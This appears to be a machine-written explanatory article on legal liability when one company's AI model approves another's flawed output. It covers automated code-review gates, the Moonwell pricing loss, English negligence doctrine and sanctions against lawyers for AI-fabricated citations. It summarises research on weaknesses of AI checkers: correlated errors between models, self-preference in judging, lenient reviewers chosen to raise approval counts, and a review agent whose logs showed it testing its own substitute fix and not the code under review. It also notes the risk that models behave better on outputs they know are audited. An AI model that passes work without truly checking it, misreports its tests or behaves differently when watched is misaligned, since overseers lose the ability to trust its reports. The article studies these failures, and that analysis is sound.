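# Who is liable when one company's AI model approves another's flawed output

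## What does it mean for one company's model to certify another's output?

Companies that use generative AI often have a separate AI model check its output. A clinic or a software firm, for example, may send a draft from one vendor's model to another vendor's model and act on the draft if the second model approves it. If an approved draft is wrong and causes harm, the loss could fall on the vendor whose model wrote it, the vendor whose model approved it, the company that relied on both, or the person who was hurt.

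### The parties and their contracts

The *producer* is the company whose model generated the flawed output. The *checker* is the separate company whose model examined and approved it. The *deployer* is the company or professional that used the approved output. The injured person is whoever the flawed output harms, and has usually never heard of the producer or the checker.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain for AI services in general, running from the developer who trains a model to a "recipient" who feels the effects without having helped produce them. It argues that nobody along the chain sees all of it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not what people will do with it, while the business that uses the model knows the task but may know nothing about the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when two companies'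 technologies interact, so neither company could have found them alone. An approval step adds another company with a partial view. The checker may not know which model wrote the draft, or whether the two models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

In the simplest arrangement, the deployer has separate contracts with the producer and the checker, who have no contract with each other. The injured person has a contract with the deployer at most. Real arrangements can be more complicated. In Critique, a feature of Microsoft's report-writing tool Researcher, OpenAI's GPT generates the report and Anthropic's Claude then reviews it, according to Microsoft. This does not create a relationship between the customer and Anthropic, because Anthropic works as Microsoft's subprocessor, meaning a subcontractor that handles customers' data, and Microsoft's product terms govern the use. Microsoft has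 withdrawn an older option under which customers accepted Anthropic's separate commercial terms. A customer with a complaint about Claude's review would therefore look first to Microsoft.

### A verdict, a gate and a certificate

People use the word "certify" for three different acts, and the differences matter once something goes wrong.

The lightest form of certification is a verdict on a single output. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, sells an AI reviewer called Copilot, which reads pull requests (proposed changes to code). Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review has included an "approval assessment" of whether the change is ready to approve. On its own, the assessment does not count toward the approvals a project requires before it merges a change, so a person still decides.

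A second model can also check a draft extensively without approving or rejecting it. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes a feature called Critique, in which one model reviews a draft's sources, completeness and evidence, then generates an improved report. The reader gets the improved report but no pass or fail judgment. Microsoft tested the feature on 100 research tasks and measured better factual accuracy than a single model achieved, although the judge was also a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Critique is meant to improve the report without "turning the reviewer into a second author", but that distinction may be hard to maintain in a dispute. If the final report contains a false statement, the earlier draft would be needed to show whether the reviewer added it or failed to remove it.

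A gate is software that automatically releases or blocks an output. GitHub's Copilot becomes one when an administrator turns on a setting, off by default, that counts its approval toward the required number. The administrator can also choose which files Copilot may approve. The review is the same either way, but with the setting on, the model's approval can take effect without a person stepping in. The deployer makes that change, not the checker.

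Intercom, which makes customer-service software, runs its own system that reviews, approves and releases code changes. In *AI is approving our pull requests*, Intercom reports that in the first four weeks of wider use, Claude wrote 497 changes that the system approved and released to customers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine each change. Its system approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds a serious problem.

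A model can approve an output without checking whether it is correct. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a system at Vercel, a web-hosting company, in which a classifier built on Google's Gemini labels each change as high or low risk. High-risk changes, such as those to payments or security, go to a person. The system approves low-risk changes, such as those to styling or documentation. The classifier assesses only whether a mistake would probably do little damage, not whether the change is correct. A vendor that sold such a tool could fairly answer a complaint about a wrong output by saying that it had never vouched for the output.

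The third act is certifying a whole system, where an outside body examines a process and states that it meets a standard. Before Intercom expanded automatic approval, it brought in its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the review process and its records satisfied several standards. These included ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An auditor who accepts the process gives no opinion on any particular change that passes through it, so a company's certificate can be valid even when its system approves a disastrous change.

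### How common this is

The figures for 2026 come from software, where companies log every approval and can publish the totals. Intercom reports that AI agents drive over 93% of the changes to its two main codebases and that over 19% of all changes are approved automatically, with no human reviewer. At Vercel, 58% of the changes to one large codebase merge without a human reviewer. Both companies sell AI products, so they have reason to advertise the practice.

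Amplifying, which tracks public projects on GitHub, found a similar pattern in a wider sample. Of 268 merged changes that AI agents had written, 54.5% had no human reviewer, in a window from mid-July to mid-August 2026. This does not show that another model approved the changes, and some of them probably had no review of any kind. Writing code with AI is now close to universal, but *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only 30% of development teams have full governance in place for it.

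The human review that these systems replace was often thin. Before Vercel introduced its gate, people approved over half of the changes without comment and rubber-stamped 18% in under five minutes. Thin review can blur the line between a verdict and a gate. Reed and colleagues treat responsibility as unchanged when a system only advises, since a human makes the final decision, but they warn that this person may stop exercising judgment and simply pass on the AI's suggestions. A deployer whose reviewers do this has a gate in practice, even if its procedures call it something else.

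### The Moonwell loss

One documented loss comes close to this situation. Moonwell is a blockchain lending service where users deposit crypto-assets as security and borrow against them. On 15 February 2026, an update caused it to price a token called cbETH, worth about 2,200 dollars, at 1.12 dollars. As Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* explains, one cbETH exchanges for about 1.12 ether, and the new code used that ratio as the dollar price without multiplying it by the price of ether. This made borrowers' security look almost worthless. Automated traders paid off small amounts of debt and took 1,096 of the tokens in return, and Moonwell could not correct the price without a five-day voting and waiting period.

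The change listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none of them about the missing step. Human reviewers missed it too, and Moonwell's token holders then approved the proposal with 99.1% in favour. Rekt publishes anonymous authors, so its account of Copilot's role deserves some caution. Copilot's review in February raised no objection to the change but did not formally approve it, as GitHub only introduced approval assessments about six months later.

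The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) reports that the mistake left Moonwell with $1.78 million in unpaid loans. About 181 borrowers separately lost some $2.68 million. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) describes Moonwell's proposal to repay the borrowers, if token holders agreed, with about $310,000 immediately from a treasury and the rest from its future revenue over up to twelve months. Anthropic and GitHub would pay nothing under the plan. No court ordered the plan, so it doesn't settle who is legally liable, but it does show that the company that used the code can end up covering the losses when nobody sues.

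Mark Seemann, a software engineer, expects courts to take the same view. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) describes an imagined hearing in which a developer blames the model for a bug and the judge replies that the developer signed off on the release. Seemann is thinking of prison, though, where a model cannot be sent. A claim for money is different because the companies behind the models can pay.

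### A dosing error and a tax return

Two invented cases make the legal questions easier to follow. In one, a clinic uses company A's model to draft medication schedules and company B's model to approve them. Company A is the producer, company B the checker and the clinic the deployer. The clinic has a contract with each company, but the patient has no dealings with either. A's model drafts a schedule with a tenfold dosing error, say 10 milligrams instead of 1. B's model approves it, the clinic follows it, and the patient is injured. The loss is 900,000 euros.

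In the other case, an accountant uses the same arrangement for tax returns. Company A's model drafts an incorrect return, company B's model approves it, and the accountant files it. The client loses 900,000 euros, the same amount as in the clinic case, but suffers no injury or property damage. The client may therefore have a much harder time recovering anything from company B.

### The legal terms

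*Negligence* is liability for carelessness. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty to be careful, took less care than a reasonable person or company in that position would have, and so caused the loss. A wrong result alone doesn't prove negligence, because every checking model misses some errors. Company B's model could have approved the fatal line in the schedule even if B had built, tested and described it with proper care. The patient would have to show that B did something careless, such as selling the model for dosing without ever testing it on doses.

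A *duty of care* is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular class of people. The clinic plainly owes one to its patient, but it is much less clear whether company B does, since B dealt only with the clinic and never had the patient's name. A company that owes a person no duty is not liable to that person in negligence, however careless it was.

*Strict liability* does not require proof of carelessness. In product liability, the usual example, the injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer generally cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. The patient would much prefer this route if a drafting or checking model counts as a product and a wrong answer counts as a defect.

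*Causation* is the link between what a defendant did and the loss. Courts commonly start by asking whether the loss would have happened anyway. For company A the answer looks easy, since without its draft there would have been no tenfold dose. For company B it depends on what the clinic would have done with a rejection. If the clinic's staff habitually overrode rejections, the patient would have received the same dose and B's mistake made no difference. People do override warnings. During Vercel's trial, the classifier correctly marked a change as high risk, but a human reviewed, approved and merged it, and it caused an outage.

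*Pure economic loss* is loss of money that does not follow from injury or property damage. The tax client's whole loss is of this kind, but the patient's lost wages are not, because they follow from an injury. Courts in many countries are reluctant to let people recover such losses in negligence from someone they have no contract with, partly because one wrong statement can cost an unlimited number of strangers money. The Moonwell borrowers are probably closer to the tax client than to the patient, because nobody physically hurt them.

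*Contribution* is the right of a party that has paid to recover a share from others who are also liable. Suppose the patient sues only the clinic, which is nearby and insured, and the clinic pays the full 900,000 euros. The clinic can then seek part of that sum from A and B, though legal systems calculate the shares differently. If company B was not itself liable to the patient, the clinic cannot claim contribution from it and must rely on whatever its contract with B provides.

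Few courts have faced a loss that one company's model caused and another company's model approved. How private law applies to AI harm in general is also unsettled in places. Reed and colleagues cite a draft statement on this question for England and Wales, on which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was still consulting in January 2026. Predicting a ruling on company B therefore means looking at older businesses that sell approvals. Certification bodies state for a fee that a product, person or process meets a standard. Notified bodies do this for products such as medical devices before they go on sale in the EU, and credit rating agencies publish opinions on whether a borrower will repay. All three have approved things that turned out to be bad, and third parties who relied on those approvals have sued.

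The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers normally pay the notified bodies that assess their products, and bond issuers normally pay the agencies that rate their bonds. In the clinic case, the clinic uses the output and also pays for the check. Company B therefore has less reason to please company A, and the clinic has a contract with B that it can sue on. The patient has no contract with B and no say in choosing it, much like a patient whose implant a notified body approved.

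## How often does a checking model miss the other model's mistakes?

The rate of approved errors is the producer's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate, which is the share of the producer's errors that the checker approves. The miss rate therefore has to be measured on the kind of errors the producer makes. In an invented example, Company A's model drafts 10,000 medication schedules and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Company B tested its checker by planting errors in correct schedules, and the checker missed 10% of the planted errors, so B expects it to approve 20 of the wrong schedules. But the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, and the checker misses 40% of them. It approves 80 wrong schedules, four times as many as B expected.

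The check still stops 120 of the 200 errors. But if the checker also rejects 5% of the 9,800 correct schedules, the clinic's staff see 610 rejections, of which 490 are mistaken. Staff who learn that four in five rejections are wrong may start to override the checker, which would help B dispute causation.

In negligence, a defendant is generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen. Once B has measured a 40% miss rate, it can hardly call an approved dosing error unforeseeable. The figure does not prove that B was careless, but a court may ask what B did next, such as whether it warned clinics or kept selling the tool for dosing. Declining to measure is a poor defence, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have found out before selling.

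### Miss rates on real errors

Most measured rates come from software, where tests can show that an output is wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, took 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Of these, 55 passed the usual tests but were wrong. Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family, which could read the code and run their own tests, reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%). The worst, the smaller Haiku model at low effort, accepted 43 (78%).

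Shen and colleagues then repeated the calculation with real rates. About 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong, or 167 in every 1,000. Opus at high effort would approve about 76 of those 167. Correct patches would make up 91.2% of the patches it accepted, up from 83.3% before review.

The 45% may be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that compared the stricter tests with the original bug reports judged that the reports did not require what the tests checked, so some of those approvals may have been right. In a lawsuit, company B might likewise start by denying that the output was wrong.

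Moving Opus from low to medium effort cost about five cents more per review and caught 11 more of the 55 wrong patches. Moving from medium to high caught only one more. Courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, so a vendor or clinic that chose the cheapest setting for a dosing check would have trouble justifying the five cents it saved.

The figure is very different on an easier task. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a coding agent that judged 300 small benchmark programs and had permission to run them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). The agent ran commands in 171 of its reviews, but in 168 of those it had first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A log used as evidence that a checker ran tests may therefore not show that it tested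 the output under review.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When two models' errors are correlated, meaning they tend to fail on the same cases, the checker misses more of the producer's errors than its general accuracy suggests. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss the producer's errors at its usual error rate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, of 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had more options, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of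 their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had one model act as judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Whenever the judge and another model made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company.

That experiment used the judge's own answers as the answer key. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) instead had nine judge models decide whether free-text answers from 39 models were right. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes more closely resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice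 version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Newer models still often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

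If two judges have the same overall error rate *e*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that the second is wrong on a case the first got wrong is *e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*). With *e* at 8% and *ρ* at 0.56, that is about 60%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 92% accuracy for a checker that misses about 60% of the other model's errors. This figure is only a rough guide to checking, because all three models were judging and none was checking another's draft. Still, Hossain and colleagues calculate that agreement among the three gives about as much information as 1.4 independent judges would.

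*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap in errors between general-purpose language models and a different type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge, even at high effort.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) suggests the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether research and coding work met lists of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding. These figures can't be compared directly with correlations, because overlap depends on how many errors each model makes. The models also differed in strictness, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in the coding work as mandatory. Models may disagree more when a verdict depends on how to interpret a requirement than when it depends on a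 fact.

If B sells its checker as an independent second opinion, the description is accurate about who owns the model but may mislead customers about whether its errors are independent. A customer who paid for independence could use B's own tests of how often the two models make the same mistakes to show that it got less than B promised. Agreement among several models is also weaker proof of care than it looks, which matters to anyone who, like the lawyer with the brief, has several chatbots check their work.

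### Does a checker from another company do better?

A checking model usually catches more of another model's errors than that model would catch itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. After allowing for each checker's general leniency, the researchers found that models were consistently more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves. A clinic that has company A's model check schedules the same model wrote should expect this weakness.

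The benefit of using a second company's model is less certain when the alternative is a good reviewer working in a fresh session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a single review by Claude in a fresh session. But the two models found partly different errors, so one review by each caught 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so it is unclear whether the difference between the models helped or GPT-5.4 was just the stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another company, scored no higher than Claude. All the material was in Korean and software matched the reviewers' comments to the errors, so the direction of the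 results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The benefit also depends on which model does the checking. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code, and it returned either the original solution or a revised one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts | Fixed in review | Still wrong | Correct drafts broken in review |
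|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 33 | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Claude missed 21% of GPT-5.5's errors and 70% of its own. GPT-5.5 also missed 70% of Claude's, perhaps because Claude, the stronger writer, failed only on the hardest problems, though ten drafts are too few to be sure. The last column raises a separate legal problem, because GPT-5.5 broke 13 solutions that Claude had got right. In those cases, the company selling the review would have caused the error, and the company selling the draft would have done nothing wrong.

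Combining reviewers from several companies doesn't reliably help either. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) pooled three reviews of each code change. Three reviews by one model caught 53.6% of the bugs that people had found only after the code was merged, and three by different models caught 52.8%. In one case every model approved a faulty line because the code comment and the author's description both stated what the line was meant to do. The models relied on the producer's account, much as Standard & Poor's once relied on a bank's own inputs.

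A checking model's strictness may matter more than whether it comes from the same company as the model it checks. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents from three companies scored one another's research papers. Codex gave each agent's papers their lowest scores and Kimi Code gave them their highest, and this difference outweighed any tendency of the agents to favour their own work. A deployer could therefore get more approvals by choosing a lenient checker.

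### What newer models have changed

Checking models are improving quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 public code changes, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, named the bug in its first five comments 47.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 5, from July, did so 71.9% of the time. The bugs came from project histories going back to 2015, so they were not specifically AI errors.

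The models were even worse at detecting the bugs a deployer might most need them to catch. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. On 800 changes from one large company's private code, the models scored up to 25.5% lower than on public code. Bugs in the private code more often required knowledge of the surrounding system.

Producer models are improving too, so a checker's miss rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the producer's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the remaining errors are so subtle that the checker misses 60% of them instead of 40%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the number of approved errors that reach the clinic falls from 80 to 60, so patients are safer even though the checker's miss rate has risen.

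### What a published figure is worth

A published miss rate can protect the vendor against its customer. If B states clearly that its checker misses 40% of dosing errors, a clinic that treats approval as final will struggle to argue that its reliance was reasonable. The figure should weaken a patient's claim much less, because the patient never saw it. If B publishes a 10% miss rate and the real rate is 40%, the clinic can complain about the published figure itself.

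A checking model's miss rate can depend heavily on its instructions, so a company can report a low rate without cheating. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models notice a missing step in a chain of reasoning. They caught 31% of these omissions with a general instruction and 79% with one that listed types of error, at the same rate of false alarms. A miss rate measured with B's best instructions is therefore a poor guide for a clinic that writes its own.

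In a test similar to the tax example, *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) planted errors in the accounts of 43 large American companies. One model that never raised a false alarm caught every error when the accounts showed exact figures, but only 79% when the figures were rounded, as they are in real accounts. Nine of the 14 models with complete results wrongly flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts, which would make them useless for deciding which accounts to approve.

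The numbers in a tax return can agree with each other even when the return breaks a rule. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes code that was wrong only because it broke a field's conventions, such as code that applied a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. Reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on how obscure the convention was, and the range was just as wide across models from several families.

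### What the tests do not measure

None of these experiments measured how often approved errors reach patients or tax clients. They counted every error equally, though a tenfold overdose and a misspelt drug name have very different consequences. They also ended when the model gave its verdict, before any person had acted on it or overridden it.

A checker's score also goes out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of checkers used to train other models, found that a checker's errors shift as the model it checks improves. It recommends measuring the checker on that model's outputs. Training is an extreme case, because it rewards the model for passing the check, but an ordinary update to A's model could also leave B with a score based on errors that A's model no longer makes.

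deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, argues that a failure rate should apply to one fixed configuration, a stated mix of cases and a limited period. The proposal has so far been tried only on synthetic data. An auditor would secretly select a random sample of live outputs in advance and check them afterwards, so that a model could not behave better on the audited ones. This requires someone to find out later whether each output was right, which is easier for a tax return than for a dose that seemed to do no harm. Small groups make it expensive. If children are 1% of a clinic's patients, an audit that samples all patients alike must be about 100 times as large as one of children alone to give the same assurance about children's doses.

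## Can the deployer defend itself by pointing to the approval?

An injured person will usually sue the deployer first, because it is the party they dealt with. In *AI Arriving?*, the law firm Capsticks lists data providers, software developers, AI developers, integration specialists, the doctor and the hospital as possible defendants when medical AI goes wrong, and says the claimant must first show that the chosen defendant owed them a duty. A claimant can easily show that the clinic owed them one.

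The clinic's natural reply is that it paid a separate company to check company A's draft, and that company's model approved it. English courts heard versions of this argument long before AI. Sometimes hiring a competent checker is all the care the law requires. In other cases it is no defence, because the defendant is legally responsible for the work whoever does it.

### The lift engineers

The best precedent for the clinic is *Haseldine v Daw* (1941). Haseldine was visiting a tenant in a block of flats when the lift fell and injured him. The owners had hired an engineering firm to inspect and maintain the lift, and its mechanic had reassembled a part badly shortly before the accident. The Court of Appeal held that the owners were not liable. A landlord without technical knowledge has to get competent help, and these owners had done so. The engineers were liable instead, although they had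 no contract with Haseldine.

The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 later enacted a similar rule for construction, maintenance and repair. The occupier must have acted reasonably in giving the work to a contractor and taken reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly, so the defence requires some attention after the hiring.

The defence is weaker when the defendant could have judged the work itself. In *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a pupil slipped on a school step that a cleaner had left icy after clearing the snow. The defendants could not rely on the cleaner, because seeing that a step is icy takes no technical knowledge.

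A tenfold overdose is closer to the icy step than to the lift, because a nurse or pharmacist who reads "10 milligrams" where the usual dose is 1 should notice. The lift is a better comparison when the clinic's staff could not be expected to spot the error, as with a rare interaction between three drugs. It fits even better when the deployer has no expertise of its own, such as a shop that has one model calculate the load on its shelving and another approve the figure, although a court might ask why the shop did not hire an engineer.

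### Duties that stay with the deployer

*Haseldine* does not help a defendant whose duty is *non-delegable*. The holder of such a duty may let someone else do the work but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council*, a child suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that a school's duty to pupils at swimming lessons in school hours is non-delegable (New Law Journal, *Negligence—Duty to take care—Non-delegable duty*, 2013).

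Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, listed the features of such a duty. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who depends on the defendant for protection. The defendant already has the claimant in its care, and the claimant has no control over how the defendant does its job. The defendant has handed part of that job to a third party, who has done it negligently. These duties are rare, as *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out, but they can arise in prisons and care homes as well as schools.

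The rule helps claimants by giving them a defendant who can pay. Mondaq's *Medical Law Briefing December 2021* (2021) explains that it lets people sue a large organisation when the person at fault has too little insurance. In *Ramdhean v Agedo*, a county court case described in Anthony Gold's *Non-delegable duty and vicarious liability in the healthcare sector*, nobody could find the dentist who had treated the patient, but the patient won against the dental practice.

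In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, applied this law to AI in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. In its example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, and would then have to seek a share of the compensation from the developer.

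Adding a second company's model does not seem to change this. If a trust cannot blame the developer of its diagnostic tool, it can hardly blame the developer of the tool that checked the diagnosis, since the trust was using both tools to do part of its own job.

The question is harder if nobody was careless. Under *Woodland* the third party must have been negligent, and a missed overdose does not by itself prove that company B was. The Taskforce's example depends on a defect in the tool, which is not quite the same as negligence. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce's view is that the holder of the duty is likely to be liable for AI harm it had to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. That leaves open whether the developer must have been negligent. A clinic's lawyers would probably press this point, which no English court has settled.

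The statement does not bind judges, though the Taskforce says judges adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. It is also unclear how many clinics resemble an NHS trust. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed a non-delegable duty to a patient treated there by self-employed dentists. But in *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), it held that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's mistake with a tissue sample, because the couple affected were not in the hospital's care as patients. The patient in the dosing example is being treated by the clinic, so looks more like the dental patient.

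### When the test is reasonable care

The doctor who followed the approved schedule faces a different test from the clinic. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and whether that practice stands up to logical analysis. An approval can help the doctor meet this test. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes a clinician who reasonably relies on an AI output that turns out to be wrong. The clinician will argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to pursue the company that made or supplied the tool. A clinic with a non-delegable duty could still be liable even if the doctor is not.

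Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports the Taskforce's view that courts will probably find professionals negligent if they exercise no oversight over what their AI systems produce. Failing to investigate a new system before using it for clients can also be negligent, and the professional should make sure that enough testing has shown it to be suitable for the task. An approval from company B's model could be evidence of testing or care, but it is doubtful whether it counts as oversight, which A&O Shearman takes to mean a "human in the loop".

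The Taskforce also thinks that professionals can be negligent for *not* using AI, as when a radiologist does without a system that is good at finding tumours. By the same reasoning, if checking models become cheap and reliable enough, a clinic that uses none may be negligent. It would be strange for the law to require a check and then give no credit for it, but a court could give the clinic credit for running the check and still find that someone should have read the schedule.

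### Lawyers who let a model do the checking

Courts have already dealt with people who used AI to check AI, but only in disputes about lawyers' filings. In the best-known case, *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), a lawyer drafted appeal briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He then filed the enhanced versions without reading them.

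The opening brief quoted earlier cases 23 times, and 21 of the quotations were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words. The brief quoted one of them on the rules for repeated summary judgment motions, though that decision never mentions summary judgment.

Mostafavi said he had not known that AI invents sources and argued that the errors were isolated. The court accepted that he had not meant to deceive anyone but held that ignorance was no excuse. He would have found the problem if he had read the cases, and the State Bar of California had warned lawyers about false AI output in November 2023. The court adopted a Florida federal judge's statement that attorneys "cannot delegate that role to AI, computers, robots" or any other technology. It held that a competent lawyer checks a model's citations before filing, just as they would check those of a clerk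 or intern.

The court ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000 to its clerk. Using the cost of processing frivolous appeals as a guide, it chose a conservative figure because he had shown remorse. It awarded nothing to the other side, partly because their lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them.

James Mixon, the managing attorney of the same appellate district, concludes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that AI cannot verify AI, and writes that Claude, Gemini and Grok amplified ChatGPT's fabrications instead of catching them. The opinion does not go that far. The judges did not examine what the other models had reported, so one of them may have flagged a quotation without Mostafavi seeing the warning. Tests also show that checking models catch some errors, and sometimes most of them. *Noland* is useful authority on who has to check a brief,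 but poor evidence of how well models check one.

Another lawyer argued more directly that an AI check should be enough. *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that in *Bunce v. Visual Tech. Innovations*, a Pennsylvania case, the lawyer had checked his citations with an AI-assisted research tool, but at least one of the cases was made up. He argued that the judge's standing order on AI had not clearly required "human verification only". The judge treated the filing as unverified and fined him $5,000, twice the penalty for his first offence.

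In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer Steven Howe represented a man at public expense in an appeal against his sentence for drug offences. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the established legal publisher Thomson Reuters, to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The briefs contained three quotations that did not appear in the sources they cited. They also misdescribed two decisions, claiming that one had reversed a sentence increase that it had upheld.

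The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that lawyers must know how their tools can go wrong, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The court denied Howe his fee for the appeal, replaced him, and referred him for possible discipline. The decision shows that a vendor's reputation does not replace checking. But CoCounsel wrote the draft and no second model approved it, so the decision does not address how much a separate approval would count.

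### Why the vendor paid nothing

*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) objects to who bore the consequences in *Farris*. Howe lost his fee, and his client lost the lawyer who had handled the case from the start. Thomson Reuters had marketed CoCounsel as reliable, yet nobody named the company in any proceeding. The paper argues that vendors of such tools should be strictly liable. It would treat the lawyer's failure to check as *comparative fault*, which reduces what the vendor owes, rather than as a *superseding cause*, which would end the vendor's liability. It predicts a verdict against a vendor on similar facts within five years.

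The imbalance is real, but *Farris* offers little guidance on whether vendors are liable. The court was disciplining a lawyer who practised before it, not deciding a claim against Thomson Reuters. If Howe or his client sued the vendor, a court would have to consider the vendor's marketing, contract and warnings, which were irrelevant to whether Howe had read his own citations.

### How far these cases carry

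The lawyers in these cases had broken a duty to the court, so nobody had to prove that the false citations had caused a loss, as the patient and the tax client would have to. The penalties were also unrelated to the size of any harm. A $10,000 sanction based on a court's costs doesn't help decide who should bear a 900,000-euro loss.

A lawyer's false citations sometimes cause a loss that could lead to a claim for damages. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that in *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York federal judge said she had to enter default judgment against a company after its lawyer repeatedly cited nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations in filings. The company lost without a ruling on its defence. If it sued the lawyer, it would generally have to show that it would have done better with a careful lawyer.

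The word "nondelegable" can also mislead because it has two senses. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* uses it for lawyers' duties of competence, supervision and candour, and *Noland* treats handing the final check to a model as a breach in itself. The school in *Woodland* did nothing wrong by hiring swimming instructors and was liable only if they were careless. A clinic may likewise use a checking model without breaking any rule but may have to pay when the check fails.

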